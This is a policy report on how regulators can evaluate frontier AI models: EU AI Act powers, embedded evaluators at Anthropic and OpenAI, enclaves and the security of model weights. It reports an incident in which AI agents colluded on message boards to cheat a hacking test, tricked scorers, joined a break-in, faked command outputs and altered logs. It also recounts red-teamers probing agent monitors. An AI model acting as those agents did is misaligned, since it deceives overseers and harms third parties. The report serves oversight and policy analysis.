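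Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to move on to evaluations and complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

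The Commission does not appear to have ordered an Article 92 evaluation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission could have ordered an evaluation confidentially, but that would be hard to reconcile with this reply.

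EU officials have tested frontier models by other means. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model in the spring, after a dispute about whether Europeans could examine it. The Commission may learn a great deal about the models' hacking abilities from ENISA's tests, but the powers in Article 92 belong to the Commission, not to ENISA.

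The lack of an evaluation after four months is not strong evidence that the Commission is reluctant to order one, because it has to read the replies before it can call them insufficient. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but did not fine it until December 2025. Frontier developers release several models in that time, so an evaluation that took as long would describe a model few people still used.

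### Models that stay inside the company

The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model that the public cannot use. It exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the Euronews report argued that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models used only inside a company may still fall under the EU AI Act. She points to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which attributed the broadest confirmed role to an internal research model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also confirmed that its flagship model, Sol, took part. The Commission would have an easier case over Sol than over a model that OpenAI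 never offered to anyone.

The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against applying it before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the duty falls on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company arguably becomes a model's provider only by putting it on the market. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a test that accidentally reaches the internet counts as real-world testing.

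Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential for providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's product code could be essential to providing that product, and a model that breaks into other people's computers could affect their rights. The Commission can therefore reasonably argue that the duties cover at least some internal models, but no court has tested this argument.

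If the Commission lost, it could evaluate the product on sale but not a more capable model that the company kept for its own research. It might still ask about that model under Article 91, if the answers were necessary to judge how the company managed the risks of its released models.

### The evaluators

Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers began. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, gives a similar figure for all AI safety staff at the AI Office. Pour Demain, a think tank that signed the open letter, had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who works on the verification and control of AI systems.

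For now, the number of qualified staff probably limits the Commission more than the wording of its powers does. Thirty-six people can read the replies from a few dozen companies, but they would struggle to run several reviews at once if each went as deep as NASA's review of Toyota's software. Outside experts could do much of the testing, but the AI Office would still have to decide what access to order, answer the provider's objections and judge the results.

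### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has no statutory power to demand a model, a document or an interview. It relies on developers' consent, including for the tests of OpenAI's o1 model whose results it published jointly with its US counterpart in December 2024.

Other British regulators can compel access for narrower purposes. The data protection regulator can inspect how a company handles personal data, and Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can require an online service to show how its algorithms work. Neither could use these powers for a general review of whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

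The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill. A private member's bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced in March 2025 would require AI businesses to let accredited outsiders audit their systems. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

The British arrangement has given officials early access and years of testing experience, which the AI Office is only starting to build. But if a developer refuses access, or offers a week with an API when the reviewer needs a month with the weights, the Institute can only decline to test or publish a more cautious result. The Commission can order the developer to provide access and fine it if it refuses. It has not yet done so, so nobody knows how quickly a developer would comply or how a court would rule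 on the order.

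## Examining material at the developer's offices or taking copies

The EU's rules let the Commission request a model's weights but don't specify where reviewers should examine them. A reviewer can work over a network connection, in a locked room at the developer, at a desk among the developer's staff, or on a copy in a government building. The choice affects how easily someone could steal the model, whether the reviewer can repeat a test later, and whether they can prove what the developer showed them.

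### Four arrangements

With a remote interface, the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer opens accounts with privileges that customers lack, such as reading the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning the model or switching off filters. The reviewer sends tests from their own computers, and the developer closes the accounts when the agreed time is up. Evaluators can combine this access with work inside a company. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR drew on its own tests of four companies' internal models and on a recent embedded red-teaming exercise. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

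A secure room is suitable for examining documents, logs and source code. The reviewer and the developer first agree on questions and a list of files. The developer then loads the files onto computers with no outside connection. The reviewer leaves their phone at the door and submits any notes for checking before taking them out. Michael Barr's team read Toyota's source code in a room like this.

After vetting an embedded evaluator, the developer gives them a company laptop, accounts and a desk. Within an agreed scope, the evaluator chooses what to read, which tests to run and whom to question, and can follow a lead for weeks while training continues. The developer checks the evaluator's report for secrets before publication.

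Before taking a copy of a model's weights, the regulator needs computers powerful enough to run the model. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them with the software they need, which may be equally secret. The regulator checks that the copy reproduces a few known answers, then runs any tests it chooses. Afterwards, it either deletes the copy or keeps it as evidence.

| | Remote interface | Secure room | Embedded evaluator | Copy at the regulator |
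| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft risk | Low for weights; a stolen login exposes the model's answers | Low; a visitor can still remember what they read | Low for weights, higher for other secrets | Highest, because thieves have a second target |
| Independence | Reviewer picks the tests; developer runs the servers | Developer supplies the files | Free to follow leads within the scope, but dependent on the host | Highest; the developer cannot interrupt |
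| Repeating a test | While the developer keeps that version running | On a return visit | While the placement lasts | At any time, if the software still works |
| Keeping evidence | The reviewer's own queries and answers | Notes that the developer has cleared | Material that the developer has cleared | Everything, including the model |
| Who can watch the reviewer | Developer, through server logs | Developer, through its computers and staff | Developer, through its laptops, accounts and staff | Only the regulator |

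These are the usual terms, and a contract or law can change some of them, as the EU's rule on switching off logs does.

### Secure enclaves

Sometimes both sides have secrets. A developer will not hand over its weights, while a government may have classified questions about weapons that it cannot show to a company. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its working memory, so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read it. A test would run like this:

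1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will give the model the questions and score its answers.
2. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed statement of exactly what it has loaded. Each side checks the signature against the chipmaker's key.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights and the reviewer sends encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key only to the approved program.
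4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score, then erases the rest.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried the enclave method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in. The pilot is weak evidence that an enclave would protect a frontier model, because nobody had a reason to steal the public model and because a frontier model has to run across many processors at once.

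Enclaves work best for fixed tests with short results. A reviewer looking for a model's hidden aims wants to read transcripts and change the questions along the way, and each extra output could leak secrets. The hardware is also vulnerable to attack. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which whoever hosts the test has, so a data centre that neither side controls would be a better place to run the test.

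### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of on-site work after a serious incident. METR had called for such inquiries in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving, and it wanted independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, including what "motives" drove the agents and how training had produced those motives.

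METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on 26 August. The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and a METR contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because the initial data had gaps.

Goyal and colleagues note that the team could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack.

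In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both episodes, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal inquiry were out of scope.

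The team still learned things it could not have learned by testing a finished product. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and 700 of them had joined the attack, most often to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An internal model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5%.

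The three-person team could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so it relied heavily on AI agents, mostly running on Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. One of these agents described a malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive, and the team had to correct the account. OpenAI gave the team free computing for the analysis, worth about $400,000 at its list prices.

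METR accepted no payment and stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Its account of that one week looks reliable. But OpenAI chose the week, and the account doesn't show whether it was typical.

Longer visits with a narrower scope have gone better. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks trying to get past the company's systems for monitoring its own agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. When its exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It has since started monitoring them for its most capable models.

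### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until autumn 2026, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but readers would never learn of a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

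The arrangement that Anthropic announced in October removes the veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's four agreements followed a month later:

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
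| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's own risk team can use | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets the priorities within it | Redaction of confidential information |
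| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internals, to monitor and debug training | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix problems before anyone published them. Such delays are normal for security flaws, since an attacker could use an unfixed one. They are harder to justify when the finding is about a decision the company has already made, and if a model is changing fast, a long enough delay would make a finding about it useless.

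The restriction on Transluce is more serious. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so Transluce could not publish a finding that a similar model had the same tendencies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also report which access requests OpenAI refused. It rejects the label "employee-like" for its own access.

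Access to staff is limited too. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

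Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also gives the company advance notice of what its employees have told the assessors, which could discourage employees with concerns from talking.

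In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four choices but concludes that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems right because the team's main readers are the researchers it is helping.

Even when a reviewer has good access, the public may see little of the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the effect was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.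 Readers could not check the calculation, but without METR they would not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

### Resident bank examiners

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators, he cited banking as a precedent. The largest American banks have teams of government examiners who work in their offices all year. The law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Examiners read loan files, board minutes, internal audits and the risk reports that managers use. They also meet regularly with those managers and keep most of their findings confidential.

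Years of daily contact can make examiners too sympathetic to the bank. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that staff hesitated to challenge banks or their own superiors. One employee told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings of her colleagues' cautious dealings with the bank. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this.

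On-site examiners can also miss what a firm is doing. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives in 2012 while dozens of examiners worked on its premises. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of its routine reports, and that the examiners had not noticed when some of those reports stopped arriving.

Examiners who do notice problems may be slow to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

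Some remedies are simple. Agencies rotate their lead examiners between banks, and federal law bars a senior examiner from working for a bank they supervised until a year after leaving the agency. OpenAI's rules for assessors also include cooling-off periods.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with banks makes the AI arrangements look better than they are. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

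The first problem also arises at banks, so it is a reason for rotation and disclosure rather than for keeping evaluators out. The last objection is stronger because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after an awkward report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who can also recommend penalties. METR can publish, though, which most bank examiners cannot do.

A company that chooses its own reviewers can leave out the government's. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute before release, days before Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators. A government team inside the developer would fix this. Lena also reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

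The Commission would need broader powers to carry out the Hungarian proposal. Its present powers cover particular evaluations and include no express right to enter a developer's premises. It would also need more staff, because a resident team of six at each of five developers would take 30 of the 36 people in its evaluation unit. *Tanács Zoltán* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that on 1 December Hungary's science and technology minister called for the EU to act jointly and seek an international agreement on AI safety. An agreement with the United States would matter because the largest developers keep most of their staff there.

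### Is on-site review always safer?

Giving a regulator a copy of a model's weights usually increases the risk of theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5% chance of stealing a copy from the regulator. If the two risks are independent, keeping a copy for the whole year raises the total risk from 2% to 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. Keeping it for 30 days raises the total to only about 2.4%. The added risk therefore depends about as much on how long the regulator keeps the copy as on how well it guards it.

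Attackers do target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for running public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody got anything sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses.

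Tampering is a danger as well as theft. On-site reviewers depend on the developer's computers and records, and in July 2026 those were not safe from the models under investigation. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes were easy to spot. The agents also altered some activity logs but, as far as the team could see, did not succeed in changing the records behind the transcripts. A more capable model might succeed, and a reviewer working on the same network could then be examining an edited record. Logs copied to a separate system as events happen would be safer evidence.

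An on-site review can also end before reviewers have answered all their questions. OpenAI may have made the world safer by locking away the model behind the attack, but this also prevented METR from testing whether the model would do the same again. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Tests can be repeated only if someone keeps the model in working order.

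Embedding reviewers at the developer's offices creates its own security risk, because six people who can read training plans, safeguards and internal messages could leak far more than a reviewer with an API account. If reviewers only need to find out whether a model can help with a specified attack, letting them query it remotely is probably safer than embedding them.

### When a copy is justified

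Most of the reasons for taking a copy apply to records rather than weights. California's regulator needed its own copy of Cruise's video, but nobody could have driven a taxi with it. These rules would keep the two apart:

- Copy logs, transcripts, test results and filter settings routinely, after removing personal data that the review does not need. A leak would embarrass the developer or help an attacker, but would not give anyone the model.
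- Copy weights freely if the developer has already published them.
- If a model may be evidence, first order the developer to preserve a sealed version that can still run. Take a copy only if there is reason to think that the developer will not or cannot comply.
- If the reviewer's questions are secret, try an enclave first. A copy is justified when the work needs open-ended exploration that an enclave cannot support.
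- Take the weights if the developer, or the model itself, could interfere with tests on the developer's systems and a neutral data centre is not available.
- Do not take a copy because it is convenient, or because the developer's interface is slow. The regulator can order a faster interface.
- Refuse a copy that the regulator cannot protect at least as well as the developer does, and set the date for deleting it before it arrives.

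## Securing model weights inside government systems

A regulator needs to compare the security of government systems with that of developers' systems to judge whether it can protect a copy of a model's weights as well as the developer does. There is little public evidence on either, but there is enough to rule out some arrangements.

### What a thief gets

Regulators already hold secrets whose leak would hurt companies, such as drug formulas and banks' loan files. But someone who steals a formula still has to manufacture the drug, and a loan file goes out of date. Someone who steals weights can use the model as soon as they have the hardware to run it.

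According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, the computing power to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen model of that kind would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, which remain on the developer's servers, and can remove much of its refusal training by fine-tuning. The developer cannot close the thief's account or take the model back. Anthropic makes the same point about weights that companies publish deliberately, saying that their use is very difficult to monitor and that nobody can withdraw them.

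A stolen model loses its advantage over time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and many Chinese models are free to download. Theft therefore does the most damage in a model's first months, which is also when a regulator is most likely to want a copy.

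### Moving two terabytes

The size of the weights helps whoever is guarding them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would need 16,000 seconds to send it, about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could finish overnight. A limit on outgoing data makes the theft much slower:

| Outgoing limit | Full model, 2 terabytes | Compressed model, 0.5 terabytes |
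| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The compressed figures assume that the thief first rounds each parameter to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but still useful.

A regulator can set a much lower limit on outbound data than a developer with millions of customers can. If a reviewer collects a million answers of 4 kilobytes each, they total 4 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link can carry in about nine hours. An intruder who completely controlled that link throughout a 30-day review could remove at most 324 gigabytes, less than even the compressed model.

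RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on network traffic. Some thought them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The limits should interfere little with work at a site that only runs tests. However, they do not stop someone from carrying data out on a drive, and a thumb-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes.

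### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 security and AI specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
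| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no personal devices nearby |
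| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely separate network; supervision of everyone with access |

The levels are benchmarks, and a government security certificate alone does not show that an agency meets one. FedRAMP High, the strictest US standard for unclassified cloud services, is one of many measures for SL4, and SL5 includes other measures besides protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

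The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024.

### Where developers and governments stand

Outsiders have to estimate developers' security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly Security Level 3 (SL3). Lisa Thiergart gave a lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, saying that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier companies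 falls short of SL5.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to protect its model weights from most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next edition, reports Anthropic's view that no frontier developer can yet defend against such attackers. Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting as companies close off other ways to copy a model's abilities.

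Anthropic has improved some of its defences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after the company decided that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry.

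Governments disclose even less about how they would guard a model. Earlier in 2026, when OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a journalist asked how the Commission would secure it. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission's spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. Such details may not belong in a public briefing, but a developer would need them before handing over weights.

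The nearest precedent is Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. They run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and every user needs a security clearance. In February the most capable Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Anthropic's best model at the time. Claude Gov shows that a commercial model can run on classified systems, but it doesn't show that those systems would stop a state determined to steal the model.

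### Breaches of government bodies

Four well-known breaches exposed secrets that American agencies held about people or companies:

| Target | Period | What the attackers reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management | May 2014 to April 2015 | Background-check records on 21.5 million people and 5.6 million people's fingerprints |
| EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system | 2016 | Unpublished company results, which traders used before at least 157 earnings announcements |
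| Customers of SolarWinds, a software supplier | About March to December 2020 | Systems at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator | June 2023 to February 2025 | More than 150,000 emails |

The personnel office's attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials. Staff were preparing to expel an earlier intruder and did not notice the new one. The EDGAR hackers stole test filings, some of which contained real earnings results, and traders made at least $4.1 million from them. In 2016 the SEC found the flaw the hackers had exploited, but it did not disclose the breach until September 2017.

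In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a routine update to network-monitoring software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. A private security company discovered the attack. Federal courts responded by accepting their most sensitive documents only on paper or a secure device and storing them on computers with no network connection.

The OCC breach is the closest parallel to a leak from an AI regulator, because the hackers read emails containing material that the agency used to supervise companies. OCC (2025) acknowledged that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The agency's acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The hackers had used a service account (one meant for software) with administrator privileges, according to the OCC's letter to bank chief executives.

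The OCC's first public notice, on 26 February 2025, mentioned only a limited number of accounts. In April, Claims Journal (2025) reported that the hackers had been able to read emails since June 2023. S&P Global reports that many banks learned of the breach from the press.

Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack (2)* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had paused electronic sharing with the OCC after the hack. The Paypers adds that Bank of America switched to channels it considered safer, while Citigroup made no change, reportedly because of its existing oversight conditions. Some banks cut back even though they are legally obliged to answer their supervisor, so an AI developer that had shared its model voluntarily could stop altogether.

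Other agencies that hold business secrets are also targets. SC Media's *Over 150K Treasury OCC emails compromised in almost two-year breach* reports that Chinese state hackers had targeted the Treasury's sanctions office and the committee that reviews foreign investments.

The four breaches affected office systems and filing services that many people used every day. They show little about how well an agency would guard one file on isolated computers, but they are good evidence against keeping weights on an agency's ordinary network. The OCC's attackers had access for about 20 months. Intruders with access to a test site's systems for that long could copy every model that passed through, even if the regulator deleted each one after 30 days.

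### Classified networks and developers' lapses

Classified networks seem much harder to break into from outside. The Justice Department, one of the agencies affected by the SolarWinds attack, said it had no indication that the hackers reached its classified systems. Secrecy may hide some failures, but insiders caused several of the largest known losses.

In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing them. An internal CIA review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so he could have stolen a 2-terabyte model the same way. The review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives.

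The National Security Agency (NSA) also lost hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used one of them and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's count. Microsoft had already released a patch that protected anyone who had installed it, but no patch could disable stolen model weights.

Developers have also had breaches. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to its Mythos Preview model, though not to the weights. In October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents from the startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said no weights were exposed.

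A regulator could in principle protect its copy of the weights better than the developer does. The developer has to keep a commercial model online for customers, often in several data centres. A regulator could run a 2-terabyte model in one guarded room, on two servers with eight processors each and 192 gigabytes of memory per processor. Large test programmes would need more machines, and isolation would slow the adoption of new tools, but the site would still be far smaller than the developer's.

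### How extra copies add up

The risk of theft grows as more regulators hold copies of the weights. If each of n sites has an independent probability p of having its copy stolen in a given year, the probability of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration, this probability would be 3% for one site, 14% for five and 26% for ten.

In practice, the weakest site accounts for much of the total risk. Suppose the developer's risk is 2%, three regulators each have a risk of 1%, and a fourth has a risk of 10%. The combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99³ × 0.90, or about 14%. Halving the developer's risk would reduce this by less than one percentage point, while removing the weakest site would reduce it to about 5%.

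These figures assume that thefts are independent. If the sites share a flaw, as SolarWinds customers did, thefts are more likely to happen together. The chance of at least one theft would then be lower than the formula gives, but never below the weakest site's 10%.

Early leaks of leading models came from copies held outside the developer. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA weights with approved researchers, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week later. In 2024 Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of a model. Neither recipient was a government, but both cases show that a developer can lose control of weights without a break-in at its own company.

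### Controls to have in place first

Before it accepts weights, a regulator would need at least these controls:

- Staff vetting. Investigate everyone who can reach the weights, including administrators and contractors, and repeat the checks while they have access. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, which should be easier for a test team.
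- Isolated hardware. Keep the machines off the internet and the agency's own network, cap outgoing data in hardware, and ban phones and drives from the room. Isolation also helps contain the model. After its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access by default.
- Two-person access. Split the decryption key so that no one can load or move the weights alone. Apply the rule to administrators and automated accounts, since the OCC's intruder used an account that was both.
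- A restricted interface. Let testers send prompts, read activations and fine-tune the model through software that cannot export the weights.
- Logging. Send a record of every access to a separate system that neither testers nor administrators can edit, and have someone compare the data leaving the site with the expected results.
- Deletion. Encrypt the weights from the start. On the agreed date, destroy the keys and then the drives, with the developer as a witness. Include backups and fine-tuned versions, which are copies too.
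- A rehearsal. Hire an outside team to try to steal a dummy file of the same size before the real one arrives.
- Prompt warning. Tell the developer about a suspected breach within hours, so that it does not have to learn of one from the press.

The controls on this list are closer to SL4 than to a civilian agency's ordinary security. An agency that cannot afford them could still test the model on the developer's systems.

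### Use for another purpose

An agency that keeps its copy of the weights secure can still misuse it. A model that helps engineers test software for flaws could also help an intelligence service break into a foreign network or the police break into a suspect's phone, especially if the copy has no safeguards.

Governments already want such models. Claude Gov refuses fewer national security requests than ordinary Claude, and Anthropic wrote in February that it did not monitor how people used it. But Anthropic supplied Claude Gov for national security work, while a developer that hands over weights for a safety review has not agreed to any other use. The US Trade Secrets Act would give that developer limited protection, because the Act does not clearly prevent an agency from using a secret itself.

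Governments can also change their promises about how they will use data. Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use data from its Covid contact-tracing app only to trace contacts, and many people joined on those terms. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes.

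The agencies best equipped to guard a model may also have the most use for it. In November 2024 the body now called CAISI set up a testing task force that included the NSA. The NSA has secure facilities and experts who can judge a model's hacking abilities, so excluding it would weaken the tests. Letting NSA staff advise on tests would be safer than giving the agency its own copy of the model.

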